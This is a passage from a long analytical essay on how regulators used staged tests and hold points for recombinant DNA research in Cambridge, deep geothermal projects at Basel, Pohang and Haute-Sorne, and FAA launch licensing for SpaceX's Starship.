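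The city manager, James Sullivan, had to appoint a review board. He explained in the City of Cambridge's letter to the council (1976) that he had decided against mixing supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, because each side would spend its time trying to win over the neutrals. He had also rejected a panel of scientists. The council was involved only because scientists disagreed, and he thought it would be very hard to find any who knew the subject and had not already made up their minds.

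Sullivan chose residents instead. They included a nun from a Catholic hospital, a structural engineer, a public health nurse, an infectious disease doctor, a former mayor who sold heating oil, and Sheldon Krimsky, who taught urban policy at Tufts University. The city's health commissioner was the chair. According to Talbot, none of the citizen members knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand.

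The board could hire consultants and ask for the universities' laboratory plans. It met twice a week for four months, Cambridge Day reports, and heard more than 75 hours of testimony from both sides. Its members compared themselves to a citizens' court and wanted proof that the research was safe "beyond all reasonable doubt". Nobody could have proved this for work with so short a record. The board looked for extra safeguards to make up for the missing evidence and recommended that P3 research go ahead with them. George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported it, both praised the board's work in The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Eventually*. Their praise shows that the procedure was fair, but not that the board judged the risk correctly.

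The council rejected Vellucci's proposed ban, as Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research*, and voted nine to none on 7 February 1977 to make the board's recommendations law. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines binding on everyone in the city, including companies. It also required P3 experiments to use organisms of at least EK2 standard, and prohibited experiments that needed stricter containment than P3 and EK2. Institutions had to test their organisms for antibiotic resistance, try to detect escaped bacteria in laboratory workers' intestines, and report unusual illnesses. The fine for breaking the rules was $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the laboratory.

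Time's *Doomsday* called these standards only slightly stricter than the NIH's. But if the NIH later lowered the containment level it had set for an experiment in June 1976, the ordinance required a new city committee, the Cambridge Biohazards Committee, to approve the experiment before anyone could do it at the lower level. David Baltimore, a Nobel Prize-winning virologist at MIT, complained that the city was forbidding work that the NIH allowed. The next health commissioner, Melvin Chalfen, was unsympathetic and thought that if biologists had no organism safe enough for an experiment, they had a reason to create one.

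### The polyoma experiments

The review board had relied on testimony, but biologists could test part of the hazard directly. A group at the NIH chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily and can cause tumours in newborn hamsters. They spliced the virus's DNA into weakened K-12 bacteria under P4 containment, fed the living bacteria to mice, and later found no infection in the animals. The experiment was meant as a worst case. If bacteria carrying a complete tumour virus could not infect the animal most vulnerable to it, bacteria with less dangerous genes seemed unlikely to start an epidemic.

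To interpret this result, the group also had to know how infectious the viral DNA was without bacteria. In *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979) found that injecting a ten-thousandth to a thousandth of a microgram was typically enough to infect a mouse. The injected DNA was still 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient at causing infection than the virus itself. Mice that ate micrograms of the DNA, at least 1,000 times the infective dose by injection, did not become infected.

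The injections showed that the group's methods could detect an infection, which makes the negative result from feeding more convincing. But some of the spliced DNA infected mice when the researchers injected it, particularly when it contained two copies of the viral DNA end to end, and some caused tumours in hamsters. In January 1980, critics wrote to the federal health secretary that the experiments had revealed more danger than expected. This claim was weak because nobody had doubted that a tumour virus's DNA could be harmful, and a laboratory accident is much more likely to make someone swallow bacteria than to inject them with purified DNA.

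The critics had a stronger case about what the experiments had left out. The NIH group had tested one virus, polyoma, in a feeble strain of one species, *E. coli*. The critics wanted tests with wild strains of *E. coli* and with gut bacteria that live without oxygen. They also asked what would happen if bacteria that made insulin or another hormone settled in someone's intestines, and what large quantities of bacteria would do in a sewer. The polyoma experiments could not answer these questions, which mattered much more once companies began to plan factories.

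### From 10 litres to a factory

The 1976 guidelines barred experiments with more than 10 litres of culture. The scientists at Asilomar had chosen this figure because it was about the most that an ordinary laboratory centrifuge could conveniently handle, according to *Human Insulin from Recombinant DNA Technology*, a 1983 article by Irving Johnson. Johnson directed research at Eli Lilly, a drug company that had just begun selling insulin made by recombinant bacteria. He complained that the Asilomar meeting had included too few experts on infectious disease or industrial fermentation, and said that nobody there had suggested that a larger volume of a safe organism was more dangerous.

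Johnson had a commercial interest in the argument, but it is sound if the organism is safe. Suppose each millilitre of a culture contains a billion bacteria, of which one in 100 million could survive outside the laboratory. A 10-litre spill would release about 100,000 survivors, and a 1,000-litre spill about 10 million. The larger spill is no more dangerous if the bacteria cannot hurt anyone, but it is about 100 times as dangerous if each survivor has a small chance of starting an infection. A volume limit is therefore a reasonable precaution while regulators are unsure whether the organism is safe.

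From December 1978 the NIH's director could approve exceptions. An applicant described its process, the NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee reviewed it, and the director decided. Companies did not have to apply, but several did, and the NIH approved large-scale production of insulin, growth hormone and interferon, among other products. In April 1980 it published containment recommendations for large-scale work. A federal workplace safety institute inspected Eli Lilly's research facilities and reported favourably on them. By 1983, 51 companies had registered their safety committees with the NIH. This gave the NIH information about private work, but the NIH could not stop a company that ignored its advice.

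In 1986 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, recommended only minimal containment, under what it called good industrial large-scale practice, for factories using organisms of "intrinsically low risk". It expected the vast majority of factories to use such organisms. For a modified organism to qualify, the original organism had to be harmless, and either have a long record of safe industrial use or be unable to survive for long outside the factory. The inserted DNA had to be well understood and free of known harmful sequences, and the modified organism had to be as safe in the factory as the original.

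Under the OECD's criteria, a regulator who has no record for a new organism can use the record of its parent, provided that the added gene does not make the organism more dangerous. This is easier to show for a yeast that makes an enzyme than for one that makes a powerful hormone. The 10-litre figure remained in the NIH guidelines, but extra rules now applied above it. In the 2002 version, *Appendix K-I. Selection of Physical Containment Levels* still required any institution working above 10 litres to follow separate containment rules and appoint a biological safety officer.

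### Permits for Biogen and other companies

Scheffler found that the Cambridge council accidentally repealed the city's recombinant DNA ordinance in 1978, and that by the spring of 1979 the biohazards committee had lost too many members to function. The mistake came to light in 1980, when Biogen, a new company with founders from Harvard and MIT, wrote to the city about opening a laboratory. The universities had still been bound by the NIH guidelines because they took federal money, but Biogen took none, so no recombinant DNA rules would have applied to it.

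That November, the council revived the citizens' review board and asked it to study manufacturing (McKibben, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*, 1980). The board learned that many buildings near Biogen's site were served by wooden sewer pipes that were more than 100 years old and notorious for leaking into basements. Laboratory tests of K-12 would not have revealed this problem. Biogen agreed to sterilise its waste before it reached the sewer.

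Biogen also accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees. It objected to an annual city review of its permit, because it was about to spend millions of dollars on a building that it might then be unable to use. Its concern was the opposite of Justice Douglas's in the Fermi 1 case, where he had worried that money already spent would influence the regulator. In April 1981 the council voted eight to one for an ordinance that created a separate approval process for large-scale work and replaced the full annual review with an annual inspection.

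On 4 June 1982, a Biogen technician poured five gallons (about 19 litres) of engineered *E. coli* down a sink. The company was then negotiating to build a pilot factory that would grow bacteria in quantities 100 times greater than the city's rules allowed. Biogen said the bacteria were not dangerous, and its president soon took water samples from nearby sewers. Despite the accident, the factory opened the following year.

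Other companies also came to prefer Cambridge's rules to having none. The Genetics Institute, founded by a Harvard biologist, first tried neighbouring Somerville, which had never regulated recombinant DNA. About 200 residents came to a meeting on the proposal, the aldermen considered a total ban, and the company left. It opened a laboratory in Boston after another local dispute and moved to Cambridge in 1982. Banks and landlords later asked Cambridge's committee for proof that a company had been through the city's approval process. Scheffler concludes that local rules helped the industry by making it easier to finance. However, the evidence comes from one city, where companies had strong reasons to be near Harvard and MIT whatever the rules.

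The City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (1993) required everyone using the technique to have a permit and renew it each year. The city could refuse renewal only after a hearing and a finding that the holder had materially broken the rules, which gave Biogen most of what it wanted. The health commissioner could still close a laboratory immediately if a violation posed a severe threat. In 1977 an experiment could move to a lower containment level only if the city's committee approved it, but under the 1993 law any change in the NIH guidelines took effect unless the commissioner acted within 60 days. If the NIH ever abolished its guidelines, the last version would remain in force in Cambridge.

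### Learning or giving way

The NIH made the first major revision to its guidelines on 22 December 1978, lowering containment levels for most experiments and exempting the least hazardous. From then until 1982 it revised them about every three months, usually to relax them further. According to Talbot, regulators learned from experience. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, experts had agreed that K-12 was harmless and that adding recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. By 1983 thousands of laboratories had produced millions of batches of recombinant bacteria without any demonstrated harm.

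One speaker quoted by the National Academies estimated that between 100,000 and a million experiments had been done without "a sniffle". By the rule of three, 100,000 experiments without an illness rule out rates above about one in 33,000. At that rate, a million further experiments could still make about 30 people ill. The record would also miss a cancer that took 20 years to appear. And because the experiments were done under containment, it cannot show how much of the safety came from the bacteria and how much from the laboratories.

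The timing supports a less favourable account, in which regulators gave way to scientists and companies. The main polyoma results appeared in print in March 1979, three months after the first major relaxation of the rules. The NIH did not propose a programme for assessing the risks of recombinant DNA until that April. By then Eli Lilly and its partner had announced that their bacteria could make human insulin, and companies were pressing for exemptions from the 10-litre limit. In Cambridge, the Genetics Institute's chief executive recalled that in 1982 Vellucci promised to "roast" the company at a public hearing but told him privately that he wanted the company and its taxes in the city.

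For laboratory work with K-12, the argument that regulators learned is stronger than the critics' argument. The Falmouth experts had evidence that the strain survives poorly in the gut, so they did not have to rely on a count of accident-free experiments, and the polyoma results later supported them. The NIH also held a public hearing and considered 170 written comments before it changed the rules. The critics had a better case on large-scale production, because the NIH began approving exceptions before anyone had studied what large releases would do. It relied on the companies' experience of containing other microbes and on the assumption that a harmless organism stays harmless in any quantity.

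Regulators kept some restrictions. In a 1981 study, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found most of the early fears unfounded, but said the techniques were still not "totally without risk", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Promise and challenge of genetics*. The office wanted strict controls to remain on work with organisms that cause disease. The 1993 Cambridge ordinance still banned work that needed the highest level of containment, and in 2009 the Cambridge Biosafety Committee still required a permit for any use of recombinant DNA in the city.

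## Deep geothermal plants and earthquakes in Basel, Pohang and Haute-Sorne

The only way to learn how the rock at a deep geothermal site responds to high-pressure water is to pump the water in, which may cause an earthquake. The NIH could test whether engineered bacteria infect animals by feeding them to mice in a sealed laboratory, but a cubic kilometre of granite can't be tested indoors. Projects at Basel in Switzerland and Pohang in South Korea used full-size injections and found out how the rock responded only then. The Swiss canton of Jura has since tried to find this out from a much smaller injection at Haute-Sorne.

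### How an enhanced geothermal system works

Rock gets hotter with depth, by about 30°C per kilometre at Haute-Sorne, so granite 4 or 5 km down can supply heat for a small power station. But granite lets very little water through. In an enhanced geothermal system, a company drills into the hot rock and forces water down the well to open natural fractures, a step called stimulation. With a second well in the fractured zone, it can pump cold water down one well and bring hot water up the other to generate electricity.

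Friction normally keeps the two sides of a fracture from sliding past each other. They slip when

τ > μ(σ − p)

Here τ is the stress pushing the sides of the fracture past each other, σ is the stress clamping them together, p is the added water pressure and μ is the coefficient of friction. Suppose τ is 50 megapascals (about 500 times atmospheric pressure), σ is 100 and μ is 0.6. Friction can resist up to 60 megapascals, so the fracture holds. If the water pressure rises by 20 megapascals, friction can resist only 0.6 × (100 − 20) = 48 megapascals, and the fracture slips.

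After the slip, the rough surfaces no longer fit together, which leaves gaps for water to flow through. Every slip is an earthquake. Most are far too small to feel, and the method would not work without them. The danger is that the water will reach a large fault that is already close to slipping. Surveys from the surface can miss such a fault, and even when engineers find one, they cannot measure the stress along all of it.

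### Basel, 2006

Engineers drilled a 5-kilometre well in Basel, a city that a natural earthquake had largely destroyed in 1356. Over six days in December 2006, they pumped in about 11,500 cubic metres of water. They followed a traffic light system, a set of thresholds for limiting or stopping the pumping, based mainly on the magnitude of the earthquakes recorded so far but also on ground shaking and calls from the public. From magnitude 2.3, they could continue pumping but not increase the flow. Above 2.9, they had to stop and let water back out of the well.

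Early on 8 December, a magnitude 2.6 earthquake led the engineers to reduce the flow and then stop pumping. About five hours after they stopped, a magnitude 3.4 earthquake shook the city. It mostly caused fine cracks in plaster, but it led to more than 2,000 claims, and insurers paid roughly 7 to 9 million Swiss francs. After the earthquake, the engineers opened the well, and about a third of the water flowed back. Three more earthquakes above magnitude 3 followed over the next two months.

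Pumping raises the pressure most near the well. After the pumps stop, the pressure keeps spreading outwards, so fractures farther away can still slip. This also happened at Rittershoffen, a geothermal site in Alsace, eastern France, where the most energetic burst of earthquakes from one stimulation came 4.5 days after injection ended (Gaucher, Lengliné and Schmittbuhl, 2026). A stop threshold therefore has to be well below the magnitude the regulator wants to prevent. In Basel, the largest earthquake was 0.8 magnitude units above the one that led the engineers to stop, and each whole unit means about 32 times as much energy.

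Nobody had made a full study of the earthquake risk before the injection. The canton of Basel-Stadt suspended the project and commissioned a study from consultants. Published in 2009, it estimated that finishing the underground reservoir would cause about 40 million francs of damage on average, and that running the plant would cause about 6 million more each year. The canton ended the project. The consultants could make these estimates largely because the injection had shown how Basel's rock responded.

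### Pohang, 2017

At Pohang, a consortium with government funding drilled two wells more than 4 km deep and stimulated them five times between January 2016 and September 2017. It alternated between the wells, starting with the second, and injected about 2,000, 3,900, 2,800, 1,800 and 2,300 cubic metres of water in turn. A magnitude 3.2 earthquake struck a day after the third stimulation.

On 15 November 2017, about two months after the last stimulation, a magnitude 5.5 earthquake struck Pohang. It injured 135 people and caused about $75 million in direct damage, and South Korea's central bank estimated the total economic cost at about $300 million. The consortium had injected about 10% more water than the engineers in Basel, but the earthquake released more than a thousand times as much energy as the one there.

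A government inquiry by Korean and foreign experts reported in March 2019 that the injections had triggered the earthquake. Water from the second well had reached a fault that nobody had mapped. There had been warnings. Drillers had lost a large amount of mud into the rock near the depth where the well crossed the fault, and the small earthquakes from the stimulations lay along a single plane. The large earthquake released stress that had built up naturally over a long time, so the amount of water injected did not limit its size.

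Korean investigators also criticised how the consortium and the authorities managed the risk. After a magnitude 2.2 earthquake in December 2016, the consortium raised its threshold for stopping work from magnitude 2.0 to 2.5 and removed the city from the list of bodies it would notify. It paused work for months after the magnitude 3.2 earthquake, but nobody reassessed the danger to the city before work resumed. The ministry supervising the project was also paying for much of it, a conflict of interest like the AEC's. A lower threshold might have stopped the work earlier, but a threshold based only on magnitude would still not have detected the pattern that indicated a fault.

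### How Jura staged its permission

Each of Switzerland's 26 cantons controls the ground beneath it and issues the permits for deep drilling. Geo-Energie Suisse wants to build a power station of up to 5 megawatts at Haute-Sorne, in the canton of Jura. The company first approached the canton's government in 2012, and the government approved the project in June 2015. The permit had 136 conditions, 21 of them about earthquakes, according to *First results from the exploration phase of the Haute-Sorne EGS project*, a paper by Meier, Zingg and other company staff.

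The rules in Canton du Jura's *Projet-pilote de géothermie profonde* required a test stimulation under "severely controlled" conditions, a traffic light system and a sensitive network of seismometers. The company also had to keep revising its risk study as new information came in, a form of planned adaptation that the canton soon had reason to use.

After the Pohang earthquake, Jura's government suspended the project and asked the company for an analysis. In December 2018 the cantonal parliament voted 30 to 25 for an immediate and permanent stop. Canton du Jura's *Grandes étapes du projet et décisions des autorités* (2026) notes that the vote was not binding, because the decision was the government's. Meier and colleagues say the company's analysis showed that the 2015 conditions would have prevented an accident like Pohang's. The company had an interest in that conclusion, but the Swiss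 Seismological Service, a public body at the university ETH Zurich, reviewed the question in 2019 and also supported the conditions.

In 2020 the cantonal government opened a procedure that could have revoked its approval. It ended the procedure in June 2022 by signing an agreement with the company for additional safety measures and closer supervision. The threat of revocation gave the canton bargaining power that regulators lack when they cannot reopen a permit.

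The agreement did little to win over residents. A court had struck down a popular initiative against deep geothermal energy in 2018, so the public never voted on it. When the municipality of Haute-Sorne surveyed its residents in 2024, 73% of those who replied opposed the project. Only 36% of those surveyed replied, so the result may overstate the opposition, but the canton had little reason to think the public had accepted the risk.

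The company divided the project into three phases:

1. Exploration, with geophysical surveys, a 4-kilometre well and the small test stimulation.
2. A second well, stimulation of the full reservoir, and a trial of water circulating between the wells.
3. Construction of the power station.

The end of the first phase is a hold point, because the company cannot begin the second without the government's consent. In March 2026 the government said it would stop the project if the exploration results showed risks above the limits in the permits, according to local radio station RFJ's *Géothermie profonde* (2026). Geothermie-Schweiz's *Publication du rapport cantonal de la phase exploratoire de Haute-Sorne* (2026) explains that the canton can order the company to dismantle the site at any stage.

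The permit also requires liability insurance for earthquakes, in case the company cannot pay for the harm it causes. The insurance must stay valid even if the company goes bankrupt, and a neutral expert must assess damage at the company's expense. Meier and colleagues report that the policy covers up to 100 million francs, and that surveyors recorded the condition of more than 2,000 buildings beforehand. A record of existing cracks makes it much easier for an owner to prove that a new one came from the project. The insurance would probably have covered the direct damage at Pohang, though not the total economic cost.

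Citoyens Responsables Jura, the main opposition group, says the insurance expires in 2026 and would cover only the five years after work stops (RFJ's *CRJ réprouve les réponses du Gouvernement sur la géothermie* (2026)). The permit requires seismic monitoring to continue until earthquakes in the reservoir have clearly declined, and appears to require insurance for that whole period, so five years of cover would not be enough if the rock remained active for longer. Switzerland's highest court did not consider lost property value part of the planning decision (Abegg, Doerig and Seferovic 2019). Owners would have to rely on compensation for expropriation or on the company's civil liability.

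### Who measures the earthquakes

The canton of Jura gets most of its seismological expertise from outside. A group of five independent experts advises it on earthquake risk, and the Swiss Seismological Service runs a monitoring network at no cost to the canton. *Overview of the Swiss Seismological Service's Efforts to Monitor the July 2025* (Ritz, Antunes and colleagues, 2026), written by the Service's staff, describes how this worked during the July 2025 test.

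The company, the canton and the Service first rated the project together for seismic hazard, possible damage and public concern. They put it in the strictest of four categories because of local opposition. As a result, the network had to detect every earthquake of at least magnitude 0.5 near the site. The Service used seven stations and added data from seven more that belonged to the company.

During the test, the Service's computers sent a text message and an email to the company and the canton within two to five minutes of detecting any earthquake above the lowest threshold. A seismologist checked the magnitude within an hour. The Service also published the earthquakes online almost immediately. The company operated the traffic light system and the pumps, but it could not hide an earthquake or quietly lower its reported magnitude.

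Independent seismologists are also useful when the cause of an earthquake is unclear. In October 2025, three months after the test, a magnitude 1.9 earthquake occurred almost directly under the site but 17 km down, far below the well. The Service scored it against a published list of criteria, and the result favoured a natural cause by close to 60%. The score was not higher mainly because the earthquake was so close to the site on the map, which counted against a natural cause. The great depth makes a natural cause more likely than the score suggests. But a company judging an earthquake at its own site would have had a strong reason to call it natural whatever the depth.

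The Service is less independent of the project's funder than of the company. The Swiss Federal Office of Energy pays for the monitoring programme and has promised the project up to 90 million francs. It also runs the secretariat of a federal oversight committee, which can make recommendations but cannot stop the work. The conflict of interest is weaker than at Pohang because the canton makes the decision and the measurements are public.

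### The test of July 2025

The company had planned the test for March 2025, but preparing the safety documents and getting the canton's approval took until July. It injected water through holes in the well's steel lining at a depth of about 3,800 metres. The canton had approved four bands for the traffic light system:

| Band | Magnitude | Required action |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below 0.25 | Continue as planned |
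| Yellow | 0.25 to just under 0.85 | Stop injecting for six hours |
| Orange | 0.85 to just under 1.5 | Stop injecting; let water flow back if more than three further orange events occur |
| Red | 1.5 or more | Stop injecting and let water flow back |

These magnitudes are on the Service's local scale, on which small earthquakes have lower values than on the moment magnitude scale that the company uses. The red threshold of 1.5 equals a moment magnitude of 1.8. That is far below the level likely to damage a building, which leaves a margin for a larger earthquake after the pumps stop. If the magnitude rose by 0.8 after a red event, as it did in Basel, the larger earthquake would measure about 2.3 on the local scale. The company's full system also had criteria for how far the earthquakes had spread and whether they might be activating a fault, a lesson from Pohang.

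Injection began on 8 July at no more than 80 litres a minute, compared with a peak of more than 3,000 in Basel. On 14 July two earthquakes of magnitude 0.3, the strongest of the test, crossed the yellow threshold. Based on magnitude alone, the company had to pause for only six hours, but it ended the injection after 430 cubic metres and opened the well to release the pressure.

*Rapport d'activité 2025*, the federal oversight committee's annual report (Français and Lupi, 2026), states that nobody felt an earthquake or reported damage. The company had expected the strongest event to have a moment magnitude between 0.8, as in an American test in Utah, and 1.8, as in Basel after a similar volume was injected. The actual magnitude was about 1.0. The committee called the test a success and praised the traffic light system. The test showed that the alerts reached the right people and that the company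 obeyed them, but it could not show that stopping would prevent a damaging earthquake, because the rock never came close to producing one.

### From a small test to a full reservoir

To predict the effect of a larger injection, geophysicists often use the formula

N = V × 10^(S − bM)

N is the expected number of earthquakes of at least magnitude M, and V is the injected volume in cubic metres. S measures how strongly the site reacts to injection, and an increase of 1 in S means ten times as many earthquakes from the same volume. The value b describes the ratio of small earthquakes to large ones, with the number falling by a factor of 10^b for each increase of 1 in magnitude.

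Suppose a company injects 12,000 cubic metres at a site where S is 0.2 and b is 1.5. The expected number of earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more is 12,000 × 10^(0.2 − 4.5), or about 0.6. If these earthquakes occur independently, the chance of none is e^(−0.6), or 55%, so the chance of at least one is 45%.

At a site where the rock is 60 times less reactive, the same volume would give an N of 0.01 and a 1% chance of an earthquake. A test showing such low reactivity would be important evidence in a project's favour. In October 2025 Geo-Energie Suisse called the results of its July test encouraging and lowered its estimate of the earthquake risk, according to Swissinfo's *Demande de concession pour le prélèvement d’eau dans le Tabeillon*. But a prediction based on a small test can still be wrong in several ways.

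The full project would also use far more water than the test. Français and Lupi report that the company plans about 30 stages of stimulation, each using 1,700 to 4,300 cubic metres, for a total of 50,000 to 130,000. A single stage would use 4 to 10 times as much water as the test. Because N is proportional to V, the 1% chance in the example would rise to about 4% for a stage at the lower volume and 10% for one at the higher volume.

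Dividing the water into 30 stages doesn't change N, because the formula counts only the total volume. The company's case for many small stages depends on fracture size, which the formula leaves out. Engineers hope that sealing off one short section of the well at a time will limit each stimulated fracture to a radius of a few hundred metres, and a smaller fracture cannot produce as large an earthquake. The stages also give the company 30 opportunities to stop. Bethmann, Alcolea and colleagues (2026), in *Seismic Risk Mitigation for Geothermal Projects in Densely Populated Areas*, add that the company will use live data to forecast earthquakes and adjust the pumping before reaching a threshold.

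When a test produces only tiny earthquakes, predictions of larger ones depend heavily on the value of b. To predict the number of events of moment magnitude 3 from the number expected at magnitude 1, a company divides by 1,000 if b is 1.5, but only by 100 if b is 1. The company designed the test partly to estimate b, and its instruments inside the well recorded more than 3,300 tiny earthquakes. The Service's routine system found four, and a search of the recordings for similar signals raised the total to 70. Ritz and colleagues considered the routine catalogue too small to establish the ratio of small to large earthquakes. The independent network could therefore confirm the strongest events, but a precise estimate of b depends on the company's data.

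The most serious omission is a large fault already under stress. At Pohang's volume of 12,800 cubic metres, the values from the example would put the chance of a magnitude 5.5 earthquake at only about one in 9,000. Pohang's own values would have been different, but no measurement in rock away from the fault could have shown how close the fault was to slipping.

Citoyens Responsables Jura says that three large fault zones surround the Haute-Sorne site. The federal committee says that the surveys found no large regional faults that the work could reactivate. Both could be right if the faults are too far away for the water pressure to reach them. But Pohang's fault was not on the maps either, so a survey that finds no such fault makes one less likely but does not rule it out. The committee suggested that other specialists in geology and rock mechanics check the company's conclusions.

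A week of injection also reveals little about decades of operation. At Rittershoffen, where a plant has supplied heat to a factory since 2016, a magnitude 2.5 earthquake on 4 December 2025 shook the ground more than the permit allowed, and the local prefect shut the plant down. A magnitude 2.6 earthquake followed eight days later. According to Révolution Énergétique's *Cette centrale géothermique française va bientôt redémarrer malgré les séismes*, investigators blamed cold water that had cooled the rock over the years and changed the stresses in it. A short test cannot reveal the effects of this cooling, and the formula does not account for it.

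### The decision on the second phase

The opponents' main scientific objection is that the July test was out of all proportion to the final project and ended too early (RFJ's *Citoyens Responsables Jura ressort du bois* (2026)). The complaint about the early end is weaker. The company stopped after crossing a safety threshold, which it would have had to ignore to continue, and the committee reports that the test produced enough data without an optional second injection of 500 cubic metres.

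The complaint about proportion is much stronger. The second well would run horizontally for up to 1,500 metres at a depth of about 5 km, through rock that the test did not reach. Earlier stimulations may be a poor guide to later ones even in the same well. *Variability of the Seismic Response of the Rittershoffen Geothermal Reservoir* (Gaucher, Lengliné and Schmittbuhl, 2026) compared a series of stimulations in one well and found enough differences to question whether the response to one can predict the response to the next.

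The company can cite projects in Utah and Nevada that have used the same method of many small stages. One in Nevada has supplied electricity for more than a year. Opponents reject the comparison because the Utah site is in a thinly populated desert. That lowers the risk to people, but it doesn't change whether sealing off sections of a well limits the size of the fractures, so the American results are relevant to that part of the hazard. They provide much less evidence about whether there is a stressed fault beneath Jura.

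The company was due to submit its final risk analysis by the end of January 2026, and the government expected to decide that spring. On 28 October the canton announced that it would not decide in 2026, because the independent experts had asked the company for more information before making their recommendations (RFJ, *Le Gouvernement ne se prononcera pas cette année sur la suite*, 2026). The company had been counting on approval by the end of the year and will have to wait at least a few more months, according to Meyer's *La géothermie profonde piétine* (2026). It also needs permission to take water from a local stream, and the canton had received 15 objections to that request by June.

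More analysis of the July data may improve the estimate of b, but it can't show how the rock will respond to a full-size stage. If the canton lets the second phase begin, it could treat the first of the 30 stages as another test and add a hold point after it. This test would be in the same place as the remaining injections, and would partly answer the objection about proportion. But by then the company would have paid for a second, much more difficult well, and the canton would find it harder to refuse the other 29 stages.

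## Starship launches from Starbase, Texas

SpaceX can fire Starship's engines on the ground and test its tanks under pressure, but only a flight shows how the parts work together at full speed. SpaceX cannot launch a small part of the rocket first, the way Geo-Energie Suisse could begin with a small injection. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches in the United States, lets SpaceX use flights as tests as long as the risk to the public stays below fixed limits.

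Starship is about 400 feet tall and has two stages. The booster, called Super Heavy, has 33 engines, and the upper stage is also called Starship. SpaceX wants to land and reuse both stages. It launches them without a crew from Starbase, its own site on the Texas coast near the Mexican border.

### What the licence covers

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025), the FAA conducts five reviews of each application, covering public safety, national security and foreign policy, the payload, the company's insurance, and the effect on the environment. The FAA has 180 days to decide once it accepts an application. The company must consult the agency beforehand, and the 180 days do not include that consultation.

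The FAA judges the danger to the public and to property, not whether the rocket will complete its mission. It can therefore license a rocket that will probably fail if the failure is likely to happen over empty sea.

Like the AEC, the FAA has to promote the industry it regulates. The financial rules also resemble those for early reactors. An operator must insure against the largest loss the FAA reasonably expects, up to $500 million for claims by the public. The government may pay up to $1.5 billion, in 1989 dollars, above the insured amount.

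Since March 2026, the FAA has done all its launch licensing under a single set of rules, Part 450, which took effect in 2021. Part 450 mostly sets the results an operator must achieve and lets the operator propose how to show that it will achieve them. One licence can cover many launches. The FAA approves a method of calculating risk, and the operator then updates the calculation with new figures, such as the latest estimate of the rocket's chance of failure.

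### Expected casualties

The main safety limit concerns expected casualties, the average number of people a launch would kill or seriously injure if the operator could repeat it many times. To calculate it, analysts multiply the probability of each type of failure, pᵢ, by the average number of casualties it would cause, cᵢ, and add the results:

E = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + …

Part 450 allows an average of at most 0.0001 casualties per launch among the public as a whole, or one per 10,000 launches (*Subpart C—Safety Requirements*, in the eCFR, the government's online copy of the rules). If a rocket has a 50% chance of failing, and a normal flight endangers nobody, a failure may cause an average of at most 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002 casualties. If each failure that injures anyone injures one person, no more than about one failure in 5,000 may do so.

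Suppose a rocket has a 40% chance of exploding over the sea, which would cause 0.00005 casualties on average, and a 10% chance of turning towards a town, which would cause 0.0006. The expected number of casualties is 0.00002 + 0.00006 = 0.00008, which is within the limit. Three-quarters of the risk comes from the less likely failure. The operator could reduce the risk by clearing a beach, choosing another route or destroying the rocket before it strayed too far.

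Part 450 also limits the risk to any one member of the public to one in a million per launch. The operator must close enough airspace to keep the chance of dangerous debris hitting an aircraft below one in a million. If a foreseeable failure could cause more than 0.01 casualties on average, and the operator relies on destroying the rocket in flight, the destruct system must have a design reliability of 99.9% at 95% confidence. By the rule of three, showing this by testing alone would take about 3,000 trials without a failure, so engineers also rely on analysis and the system's design.

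These calculations can be no more accurate than the estimate of how often the rocket will fail, and a new rocket has no flight record on which to base that estimate.

### The 2005 method

In 2000 the FAA proposed using a failure probability of 0.31 for a rocket's first 15 flights and 0.10 for the next 15. It replaced this scheme with a more flexible one in its *Guide to Probability of Failure Analysis for New Expendable Launch Vehicles* (2005), written for rockets that fly only once.

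For a rocket that has flown no more than once, the guide uses the records of similar rockets. Between 1980 and 2002, developers who had never launched a rocket successfully failed in 8 of 11 first and second launches, while experienced developers failed in 5 of 18. A developer counted as experienced if at least one of its earlier rockets had an estimated failure probability of 33% or less.

The observed failure rates are 73% for new developers and 28% for experienced ones, but such small samples could be misleading. The guide therefore uses the upper end of a 60% confidence interval, which leaves a 20% tail on each side. For new developers, this is 0.857, the failure probability at which 11 launches would produce 8 or fewer failures only 20% of the time. The same calculation for experienced developers gives 0.404.

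Once the rocket has flown twice, its own flight record replaces the reference class. The guide still uses a 60% interval, but the estimated probability of failure is now the midpoint. Two failures in eight flights give bounds of 0.10 and 0.46, so the estimate for the ninth flight is 0.28.

The FAA also accepted a simpler Bayesian estimate, which adds one imaginary failure in two imaginary flights to the real record. Two failures in eight flights then become three in ten, a failure probability of 0.30.

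The table shows how much harm a failure may cause at each estimate if the launch is to stay within the limit of 0.0001.

| Rocket's record | Estimated chance of failure | Maximum average casualties per failure |
|---|---|---|
| New developer, fewer than two flights | 0.86 | 0.00012 |
| Experienced developer, fewer than two flights | 0.40 | 0.00025 |
| Two failures in two flights | 0.72 | 0.00014 |
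| Two failures in eight flights | 0.28 | 0.00036 |
| No failures in eight flights | 0.09 | 0.0011 |

After eight flights without a failure, the FAA's method puts the upper bound on the probability of failure at 0.18. At the 95% confidence used in the rule of three, the bound would be 0.31, so the FAA's method is much less cautious about a short record with no failures. Outside reviewers considered the method valid given how little data there was, though one team found that parts of it did not follow strict statistical theory.

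Starship's estimated probability of failure depends heavily on the choice of reference class. SpaceX had flown its Falcon 9 rocket successfully many times before Starship's first launch, so the 2005 method would have classed the company as experienced and given an estimate of 0.40. But SpaceX develops Starship by flying early versions and fixing what goes wrong, so early failures were more likely than its Falcon 9 record suggested. Both Starship flights in 2023 failed, which would have raised the estimate to 0.72.

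### What Part 450 keeps

Part 450 still requires a reference class for a rocket or stage with fewer than two flights. After that, the operator must account for every previous flight "in a statistically valid manner". It must also divide the probability of failure among the phases of flight and the ways the rocket could fail, because an engine that stops over the ocean endangers fewer people than one that stops near a town.

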